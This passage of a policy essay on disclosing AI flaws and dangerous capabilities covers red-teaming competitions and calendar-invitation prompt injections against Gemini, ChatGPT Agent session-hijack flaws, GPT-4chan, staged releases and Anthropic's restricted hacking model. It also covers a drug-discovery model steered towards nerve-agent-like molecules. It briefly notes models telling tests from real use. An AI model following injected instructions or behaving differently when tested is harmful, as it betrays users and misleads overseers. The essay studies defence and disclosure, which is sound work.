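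The two competitions used different tasks, and an attack in the second usually had to stay hidden from the user as well as work, so the lower rate doesn't show that the first competition made models safer. Successes in the second competition also came at a fairly steady rate from beginning to end. Participants weren't running out of attacks that worked, so a company probably couldn't solve the problem by blocking attacks one by one.

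Gray Swan says the companies can use the data to build tests for their next models. This may be the main benefit of such competitions, but outsiders can't easily see it, and it isn't a documented fix. The companies do seem to value the competitions, and may also value the publicity. In October 2026, Gray Swan and several leading laboratories announced a new challenge with $300,000 in prizes, the largest pool yet, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*.

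The organisers of the later competition kept nearly all the successful attacks private. The 95 they published all worked on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, and none worked on the closed models. This protected the companies that could have responded fastest and exposed the users of a model that nobody can update for them. The harm is probably small, because the attacks targeted simulated tasks, but a policy based on who can fix their models would have withheld the attacks on Qwen and published those on the closed models.

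One reason to hold back the rest is that publishing every attack would have put users of the weakest models at the greatest risk. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's centre for testing AI, reports that attacks that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones. But only the British and American government institutes received all the attacks. A company didn't receive attacks on its competitors' closed models, though some of those might have worked on its own.

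### Private reports to Google and OpenAI

The clearest fixes came after researchers reported an attack to the maker before publishing it. In February 2025 a team began working with Google on an attack that used a calendar invitation to turn its assistant, Gemini, against the user. Google announced new protections in June, and the researchers presented the attack at the Black Hat security conference in August. Google's Andy Wen said the research had "directly accelerated" the company's introduction of new defences, according to *Researchers design “promptware” attack with Google Calendar to turn Gemini evil*.

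*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, 2025) rates 73% of the threats it analyses as high or critical risks to users. The researchers thought Google's protections could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Their assessment is better evidence than a company's assurance because they had successfully attacked the product themselves.

Google announced the protections two months before the public presentation, so the presentation can't have prompted them, although Google may have hurried because it knew the researchers would eventually publish. Wen's word "accelerated" suggests that Google was already working on the defences. The researchers probably led Google to introduce them sooner, but nobody outside Google knows how much sooner.

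The repair didn't stop a similar attack in January 2026, when the security company Miggo showed that another calendar invitation could make Gemini leak details of a user's private meetings. Miggo's head of research said Gemini remained open to manipulation despite the defences Google had added the year before, according to TechBriefly's *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (2026). Miggo had also reported its findings privately, and Google added further protections. TechInformed reports that OpenAI, which compares prompt injection to "ever-evolving online scams", likewise plans to keep strengthening its browser agent's defences instead of looking for a single fix.

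OpenAI's fastest documented repair followed a July 2025 test in which CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI disclosed the flaws on 12 September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and says it fixed them within one business day.

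CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but changed its mind after building a proof-of-concept attack that worked about half the time. This supports the claim that a working attack can settle whether a flaw matters. But CAISI needed to show the attack only to OpenAI.

Britain's AI Security Institute spent several months testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI says some of the reports led it to change its products and others led it to retrain the software that detects dangerous requests. The institute had inside information and access that ordinary researchers don't get, so these results don't show how OpenAI treats reports from them.

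The companies were also willing to discuss all of these repairs. A company has no reason to announce that it ignored a private report, so these examples can't show how often private reporting fails. Researchers who favour publication mostly complain about private reports that get no reply.

### GPT-4chan

GPT-4chan behaved as its creator had trained it to, so he had no accidental fault to try to repair. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a large YouTube audience, announced the model on 3 June 2022. He had further trained an existing language model, GPT-J, on posts from a message board on the site 4chan full of racist and other hateful comments. He then used bots to write more than 30,000 posts on the same board within a few days, without telling anyone they were bots.

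Many readers were confused at first but soon worked out that they were dealing with a bot because it posted so often. That defence needed no software changes, but a bot that posted less often might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Kilcher published the trained model on the hosting site Hugging Face, along with code for running it, but kept the code for the bots private. Hugging Face limited access to the model, then soon disabled it. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere, according to The Gradient (2022).

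Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote that the company would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of the 4chan experiment if he had asked. Fortune (2022) also quotes him as saying that staff had "rushed a first version" of the system for limiting access. Kilcher had contacted the company before releasing the model, but the system wasn't ready. The episode therefore gave Hugging Face a defence it could use for other models, though it seems to have sped up work already planned, as with Google's protections for Gemini.

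Kilcher asked his critics for a concrete example of harm that people couldn't have caused with older models. His argument has some force, because a skilled programmer could have trained a similar model. The Gradient replied that a finished model saves other people that work, and that Kilcher could have given it only to researchers who asked, as he did with the records of his bots' conversations. Since the main benefit he claimed was to research, limiting access would have sacrificed little of that benefit.

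On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated an open letter condemning the bots, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. They accepted that someone might have good reason to train a model on hateful text, for example to detect it, but objected to Kilcher's decision to deploy his on people who didn't know what it was. They also wrote that AI researchers had no shared norms for releasing such models. The letter had no legal force, but it made doing the same thing again a risk to a researcher's professional standing.

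Kilcher called the project a prank, so it is poor evidence about whether releasing a dangerous model works as a warning. It is better evidence about whether a released model can be recalled, because the host acted within days, under heavy public criticism, and was still too late to remove the model from circulation.

### Where to report a flaw in a model

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can report it to the maker or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and the flaw may receive a CVE number. AI models have no equally established system. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) reports that DEF CON's organisers want one modelled on CVE.

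Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a flaw. A software exploit usually works or doesn't, but a model may give a dangerous answer only occasionally. Cattell therefore thinks a report should include statistical evidence that the model fails too easily. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer three times in 1,000 attempts before a repair and once in 1,000 afterwards. The difference could easily be chance, so the finder and the company might disagree in good faith about whether the repair had worked. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). A model might therefore pass a test after the repair and still give customers dangerous answers.

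It is also unclear whom to tell about an attack. Dziemian and colleagues found attacks that worked on models from several companies, so a report to one company may leave the others exposed. Longpre and colleagues address this problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). According to the Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, the paper calls for better protection of researchers, a standard way to report flaws, and a system for coordinating the response. Such a system would do much the same job as CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws.

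Researchers have since built a working demonstration of such a system, called FLARE-AI. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* explains that they want it to cover safety problems as well as security flaws. People could then report a chatbot that gives a suicidal user harmful advice, even if nobody had attacked it. A reporting system can make sure that a company hears about a problem, but it gives the company little extra reason to act unless it also sets a deadline for publishing the problem.

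Researchers may also hesitate to report a flaw if they broke the company's rules to find it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a review of seven leading AI developers, none of which offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. Companies often restricted safety research through their terms of service or suspended the accounts of people who reported flaws. A researcher facing these risks has less to gain from reporting privately and may prefer to publish anonymously.

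The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the country's main anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. The policy also may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for racist answers, since that isn't clearly security research.

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding flaws, introduced a set of promises that AI companies can adopt, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, make limited exceptions to its terms of service, and support the researcher if someone else brings a claim.

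These promises are voluntary and cover only systems that the company owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. Many companies build AI products on another company's model, so a researcher testing a bank's chatbot might have the bank's permission but not the model maker's. To test the same attack on five companies' models with full protection, a researcher would need all five to have signed up.

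## Warning about a capability while restricting access to it

A company that builds a powerful model can test it before anyone else. If the results worry the company, it can announce what the model can do but give only selected people access at first. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, and Anthropic did it in 2026 with a model that could find and exploit software flaws far better than any model then open to the public.

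### GPT-2

GPT-2 took a few lines of text and continued them, often convincingly. OpenAI trained four versions and released them over nine months, from smallest to largest.

| Month in 2019 | Version released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The announcement of all four versions |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from every version, for training detectors |
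| August | 774 million | A first report on misuse and benefits |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector |

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions of GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and flood social media with abuse. Larger versions wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI wanted to see what people did with each one before releasing the next. It also hoped the delay would give people time to become more suspicious of what they read.

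OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. These people seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought that press coverage of its own announcement had started the discussion, so the warning seems to have briefly prompted interest in misusing the model, though with no known harm. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this kind of monitoring would probably miss governments and organised criminals.

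Four research groups studied GPT-2 as OpenAI's partners, some with early access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University picked the best of GPT-2's fake news stories and asked people whether they were credible. About 66% found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible. The figure was around 75% for both larger versions, much the same as for real New York Times articles. A propagandist willing to pick the best stories would therefore have gained little from the release of the largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing, and it produced text consistent with the ideology. The extra training also made the text much harder for an existing detector to catch.

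OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy, in tests where half the samples were machine-written. Its flags would be less reliable on a website where machine-written posts are rare. If 100 of 10,000 posts were machine-written and the detector classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would catch 95 machine-written posts but also flag 495 genuine ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be genuine.

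Outsiders soon rebuilt GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his copy and changed his mind after talking to other researchers, but two students at Brown University published theirs, so his restraint didn't keep a copy from the public. Solaiman and colleagues concede that secrecy couldn't have lasted, because OpenAI had already described the model and released a small version of it.

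Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. By November OpenAI had found "minimal evidence of misuse", which could mean that the critics were right, that the delay had worked, or that serious abusers had gone undetected. Nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-2 all at once. Staged release remained popular with some researchers, but it depends on keeping the model's weights secure. Solaiman notes that when Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, the weights leaked 12 days after the company first let people use a hosted version.

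### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Under Project Glasswing, twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic itself, could use it to find flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it didn't name. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations followed on 2 June.

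This warning had better support than the one about GPT-2, because a government body had tested the model. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending the network. Central bankers publicly warned about the danger.

The partners began to publish more fixes. In May Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. But software makers everywhere were using better AI that spring, so the partners' increase doesn't show how much Mythos Preview contributed.

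In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London tries to isolate that effect. He collected all 176,384 flaws that received CVE numbers between January 2024 and October 2026, along with 720 that appeared only in China's national database. He compared 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms over the six months before and after the launch. Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from all its models, so none of the 267 could join Glasswing.

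The method, known as difference-in-differences, measures how much the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew and takes away the growth at the Chinese firms in the same months. Anything that raised disclosures equally in both groups cancels out. Mosk fits the equation

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access,

where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products published that month and "access" is 1 once the firm has Mythos Preview and 0 before. His estimate of β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, the Glasswing firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms'. They had averaged 29 a month each, so this amounts to about 36 extra flaws per firm per month.

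Disclosures of high-impact flaws also rose, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as disclosures of flaws that cause a crash. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests the firms weren't clearing out old reports.

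### How much of the rise came from access

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. The percentages below come from Mosk's estimates, converted in the same way as the 0.784.

| Comparison | Rise in Glasswing firms' disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | About 120% |
| The 27 Chinese technology firms he identifies by name | About 90% |
| All Chinese firms, with the effect of Claude Opus 4.6 taken out | About 63% |
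| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | About 40% |

Chinese firms couldn't use Claude Opus 4.6 either, so part of the 120% may come from that model, which Anthropic released commercially in February and most of the world could buy. The last row avoids this problem because the 26 firms include companies such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe, which could use the same public models. But it covers only two months after the launch, since some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June, and the result is less statistically certain.

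Credits for finding the flaws also suggest that access to Mythos Preview explains only part of the rise. Monthly credited finds per firm rose from about 4 to 32 for the firms' own teams and from about 18 to 54 for outsiders, a larger absolute increase. Some outsiders worked for another Glasswing firm and could have used the model, but independent researchers could not. The eightfold rise in internal finds is therefore the clearest sign that the model helped.

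Anthropic didn't choose the 13 firms at random. They make some of the world's most widely used software and have large security teams, so they might have pulled ahead that spring anyway. Mosk finds no sign of this in the months before they had access, and no effect when testing a false launch date a year earlier. These checks make a gradual trend an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out something else that affected large American companies in April.

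The Chinese firms are also an awkward comparison. Five of them, mostly router makers, account for about two thirds of the group's flaws. Chinese rules from 2021 require makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days and forbid researchers to publish details before a fix exists. Tightening those rules after the launch would have reduced Chinese disclosures and made Glasswing look more successful than it was. Disclosures of flaws in Chinese products instead rose from 157 a month to 193, though Mosk can't see flaws that never reached a public database.

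### Repair and attacks

Twice as many flaws could have overwhelmed the people who fix them. To check, Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's makers. Glasswing firms repaired these flaws as quickly as before, and he can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Versions of Linux such as Debian and Ubuntu also passed on fixes for the firms' flaws about as fast as before.

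These measures count a flaw only after somebody has published it, usually with a fix, so they miss unrepaired flaws on a company's private list. Mosk points out that Anthropic reported more than 10,000 serious flaws found by its partners within a month, while his estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Most of the flaws the model found had probably not been disclosed yet. He also doesn't observe when users install the patches, so he can't say how much safer their machines became.

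Mosk also checked how often attackers used the flaws.

| When attackers used the flaw | Change relative to Chinese firms | Change relative to large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Within a month of publication | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6%, possibly chance |
| Within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7%, possibly chance | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Before publication (zero-days) | Down about 70%, from 1.2% | Down about 60%, from 1.4% |

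The 70% fall in zero-day exploitation does not show that Glasswing reduced attacks, because it measures the share of published flaws that attackers used, and the number of published flaws was growing. If a firm publishes 100 flaws one year and 200 the next, and attackers use two each year, the share halves although attackers have done as much as before. This is roughly what happened at the 13 firms, which together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months, both before and after the launch.

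Mosk therefore attributes the lower share to dilution and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". His data do show that attackers weren't using the extra flaws. Repairing them may have prevented attacks in later years, or some might never have been found otherwise. He expects any fall in the number of zero-days to come late, because attackers had mostly developed the ones they used in 2026 before the launch. The numbers are also too small to rule out a moderate change in attacks on the firms in either direction, though they do rule out a doubling.

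The number of the firms' flaws that had public exploit code within three months rose by about two thirds, keeping pace with disclosures, but attacks didn't measurably increase. This is some evidence against a simple reading of Kenna Security's figures, in which more public code means more attacks, though a few months of data on rare events can't overturn those figures.

A more basic limit is that the study can't compare restricting a model with publishing it. Mosk compares firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that didn't, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had published the model. The 13 firms would then have had it too, along with Chinese router makers, independent researchers and criminals. His results support the claim that restricted access can help well-staffed defenders, but they don't show that it helps more than open release would have. Supporters of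 release could cite the same doubling as a measure of what other firms' customers missed, and could also object that withholding concentrates power.

### VulnCheck's count

The figures look much worse for the open-source software that Glasswing examined, much of which volunteers maintain. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's records on 2 November, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 as fixed. Maintainers had received reports of 4,866 more, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes.

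The total of 37,966 is a poor basis for judging repair because it counts every possible flaw the models flagged, before anyone checked them. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed about 94%. But that rate includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The maintainers of cURL rejected 19 of 34 published reports. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them critical or high in severity, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

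The count of 217 patched flaws may be too low, since Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 for the same day (Anthropic, 2026). Garrity, of VulnCheck, had noticed a similar mismatch in September and suspected that nobody was reviewing the records properly. The gap may instead come from Anthropic's disclosure rules. Anthropic keeps the project's name and the type of flaw out of the ledger until the disclosure period ends, so a patched flaw could still be listed there only as reported to the maintainer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also checked the two sets of figures and concluded that VulnCheck's criticism is partly right but partly based on misreading them.

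Even Anthropic's own numbers show repair falling behind. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, preserves the figures for May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 150 more flaws a week, and about 23 were patched each week. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, which left maintainers to filter out the mistaken ones.

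These figures are compatible with Mosk's because they cover different software and different people. Cornelißen notes that the ledger leaves out whatever a partner such as Microsoft finds and fixes in its own products. The firms in Mosk's data have paid engineers, and his repair times cover only flaws that someone has already published. VulnCheck counts reports to projects that often have no paid staff, including reports still awaiting attention. The difference may also show in Mosk's data, where monthly disclosures rose from about 100 before the launch to 592 after June at Microsoft and from 70 to 671 at Google, but only from 9 to 10 at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects.

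Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Some may be minor, but a company with money and access to the model can evidently fix a lot of them.

VulnCheck and Mosk disagree about what it means that attackers rarely use these flaws. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, and considers the findings underwhelming. Mosk treats a similarly low rate at the large firms as a sign that defenders reached the flaws before attackers did. The data fit both readings, and deciding between them would require an estimate of how many of the flaws attackers would eventually have found. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers use, so it has a commercial reason to stress that most flaws don't matter.

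The backlog of 4,458 unpatched flaws is itself a risk. If outsiders independently rediscovered 1% of them each month, attackers could have about 45 new ones a month to use. Todd (2026), in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another access programme and created three levels of access so that more defenders could use its models. Using them only to find more flaws, without fixing them, would add to the backlog.

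The ledger lets Anthropic warn people about flaws without revealing the details. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters that a standard formula computes from the written report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash, but any change to the report would produce a different hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company publishes the report once the disclosure period ends, so anyone can check it against the hash. This stops the company from inventing or improving a finding after it has published the hash. But the hash alone doesn't show that the flaw is real, so in the meantime a maintainer still has to read the report, and a legislator has to trust the company.

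### How long a head start should last

If selected defenders get a model first, somebody has to decide when everyone else gets it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) models this decision as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and commits to a number of weeks, W, during which only the defender has the new model and the attacker has to use the previous one. If W is zero, both get the new model at once. The laboratory can also withhold it from both for the whole 48-week game.

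The defender and the attacker then each attempt one step on one flaw per week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then install it gradually over nine weeks. The attacker has to either find the flaw and build an exploit, or work one out from the shipped patch. Better models raise the chance that a step succeeds. Once the attacker has an exploit, each attack does damage in proportion to the machines that still lack the patch.

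The attacker wants as much damage as possible and the defender as little. The laboratory's payoff is

U = u − c × W,

where u is the defender's result (a negative number, since it consists of damage and running costs) and c is what each week of delay costs the laboratory.

A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average. The averages below are based on the paper's success rates for a single flaw and exclude exploits that come from patches.

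| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Average weeks until a patch ships | Average weeks until an exploit works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

If the attacker and the defender both have Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready three weeks before the patch, but if only the defender has it, the patch comes first. Giving everyone better models speeds up both sides but doesn't make users install patches any faster.

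In the full game, giving both sides better models leaves the defender about where it started. Its result moves from −13.79 with GPT-4o to −13.22 with Mythos Preview, while attacks rise from 27% of weeks to 34%. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the laboratory does best by giving the defender a 24-week head start. This improves the defender's result by 3.48 compared with public release and brings attacks back down to 27% of weeks. Landolt and colleagues think this helps explain programmes such as Glasswing. They mention that Mozilla used its early access to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox.

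The game almost guarantees that a head start helps, because better tools for the defender alone can hardly leave it worse off when it sees everything the attacker does and the attacker has no other way to get the model. The estimate of how long the head start should last is more useful, but it rests on guesses about weekly success rates, which nobody has measured. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 answer as five imaginary experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and took the rates from those answers. When they varied the rates by as much as the answers differed, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of trials. But because one model gave all five sets of answers, they may share the same mistakes. The researchers also chose the penalty for delay, and a higher penalty shortens the best head start. When the game includes one flaw instead of two, the best head start falls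 from 24 weeks to 12.

The game differs from Glasswing in two ways that matter. First, its attacker has only the old model until the laboratory releases the new one. The AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so a head start of five and a half months could end before the laboratory releases its model. Second, the game's single defender has at most three flaws to fix and always has the new model during the head start. The real defenders include volunteers with thousands of reports and firms that Anthropic won't admit to Glasswing. Still, Landolt and colleagues find that the models' speed at writing and testing patches affects the outcome more than anything else they do, which agrees with the backlog in Anthropic's ledger.

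### Removing part of the ability before release

Before publishing a model, a developer can also try to make it worse at cyberattacks. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. To limit misuse, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

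The removal doubled the share of tests the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than the old one. The removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so an attacker who switched to the new model still got most of the improvement. This fits with Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from better general reasoning about code, not from special training. If the ability usually arises that way, deleting hacking manuals can't remove much of it without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

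Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so it can't take back the remaining ability. Anyone with the hardware can also train the model further on the kind of material Moonshot removed, much as Kilcher trained GPT-J on 4chan posts. Nobody has reported how much that would cost or how many of the lost points it would restore. The removal might still delay attackers who don't know how to retrain a model, and they gain most from a release.

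Moonshot gave up very little by taking this precaution. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Other developers could therefore take the same precaution without falling behind. It is weaker as a warning, because outsiders can test only the model Moonshot published and have to trust the company's figure of 90.5%.

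### Cryptographic findings that stayed secret

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but they didn't publish the details. In early December, US officials urged organisations to speed up their switch to newer encryption, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, 2026).

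This warning worked without the attack being published, at least on officials. They acted quickly, and organisations didn't need the details to know what to do, since replacement standards already existed. But the companies had briefed the officials privately, while a bank's security chief had only the companies' word. Officials have also only advised organisations to hurry, and large organisations take years to complete the switch.

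Anthropic took the opposite approach with a different set of cryptographic results, publishing four papers on 30 November about lattice problems, the type of mathematics behind the main replacement standards. One paper describes a new attack for quantum computers, and publication let a panel of cryptographers examine it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack doesn't break the US standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to carry on with the switch. Without the papers, organisations would have had to wonder whether the encryption they were moving to was any safer than what they were leaving. Publishing was also less dangerous here, because the attack needs a quantum computer that nobody has yet.

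The US government apparently wanted tighter control. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), issued on 5 December, said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but it didn't announce a pause.

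The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supports careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Outsiders rebuilt Google's secret quantum circuits within about two months, which supports her view. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, a pause mainly takes time away from the people who would have repaired them. Her argument is for continuing the research, and it doesn't require anyone to publish an attack on encryption that banks still use. But cryptographers usually gain confidence in a new system by letting many people try to break it, and a small team working in secret can't replace them.

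## Chemical and biological demonstrations that withheld the recipe

Researchers in chemistry and biology have usually published the warning but withheld details that would help someone carry out the attack, so these fields show whether a warning can work without those details. The reasons to withhold them are stronger than in software. An engineered virus could kill people in every country, and a vaccine takes months to develop even in an emergency, then longer to reach most of the world.

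Scientists did not always withhold their methods. In 2002 they published an account of building poliovirus from chemically made DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) says this showed that gene synthesis could be misused, and that private organisations then took the first steps to prevent it. An openly published demonstration therefore helped lead to the checks that DNA suppliers run today. Poliovirus was a relatively safe choice, though, because most people were already vaccinated against it.

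### A drug-discovery model turned towards poisons

In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to give a talk on how AI for drug discovery could be misused. Sean Ekins, who runs the company, had never considered the question. The company's program MegaSyn generates molecules and normally gives lower scores to any it predicts will be toxic. Ekins and his colleague Fabio Urbina made it favour toxic molecules instead, and steered it towards compounds like the nerve agent VX.

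In under six hours the program proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, including VX and several other known chemical weapons. Many of the rest were new, and the program predicted that some would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

Urbina and Ekins described the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. They withheld the details of their approach from readers but let the reviewers see them. Ekins recalls in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, his slides for a later talk, that Spiez Laboratory approved the text before they submitted it. The editor and reviewers then cut more details, beyond those the authors had already removed.

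It is doubtful that withholding the details protected people much. The commentary described the general idea, and MegaSyn resembles open-source programs. An expert could probably have rebuilt the system, and a novice who needed the missing details would have had little chance of making a nerve agent anyway. But omitting the details didn't weaken the warning, judging by who got in touch.

Ekins lists contact with the White House's science office and National Security Council in March, the month of publication. In June he spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. He then received invitations from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and from a workshop in The Hague involving the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as a phone call from the FBI. WRAL TechWire adds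 the CIA and the State Department to the list. Ekins was still presenting the work in July 2024, at a seminar run by CISA (Ekins, 2024, *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*).

In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Lentzos said the research could be "a useful springboard for policy development". More than four years later, officials are not known to have traced any law, regulation or binding order to it. CISA's interest shows that attention can lead to little. The agency's power to regulate high-risk chemical sites had lapsed a year before the seminar, when Congress failed to renew it.

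Legislators also had no obvious gap in the law to fill. The Chemical Weapons Convention already bans any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, including molecules nobody has invented yet. Ekins instead wanted oversight of the computer research itself. The White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research in July 2026, but it covers biological agents. Even for those, it prohibits purely computational work only if a country of concern or similar party is involved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

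Ekins seems unsure whether he should have published. In one of his slides, he credits the paper with getting more people to engage with the problem, then asks, "should it have even happened?"

### Designing a molecule and making it

Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug design, therefore treats the work as evidence of how easily a drug-discovery program can be redirected, not of how toxic those molecules are.

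The threat from the 40,000 molecules depends on what share are really as toxic as predicted and what share of those are practical to make. Nobody knows either share. If both were 1%, only four molecules would matter, and if both were 10%, 400 would. The program did propose VX and other real weapons that weren't in its training data, which suggests that its predictions had some value, although an attacker gains nothing from rediscovering VX.

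Past attacks also suggest that attackers don't lack ideas for poisons. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway with sarin, which chemists had known about since the 1930s. The cult had trained scientists and a great deal of money, but its sarin was impure, and a list of new molecules wouldn't have fixed that. A purer batch would probably have killed many more people.

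A new molecule might also help an attacker get past export controls and suppliers' checks, which mostly name particular substances. This is a good reason to keep the structures secret, as the paper did. Officials could start thinking about the weakness of such lists without seeing any of the 40,000 structures.

### A private fix for DNA screening

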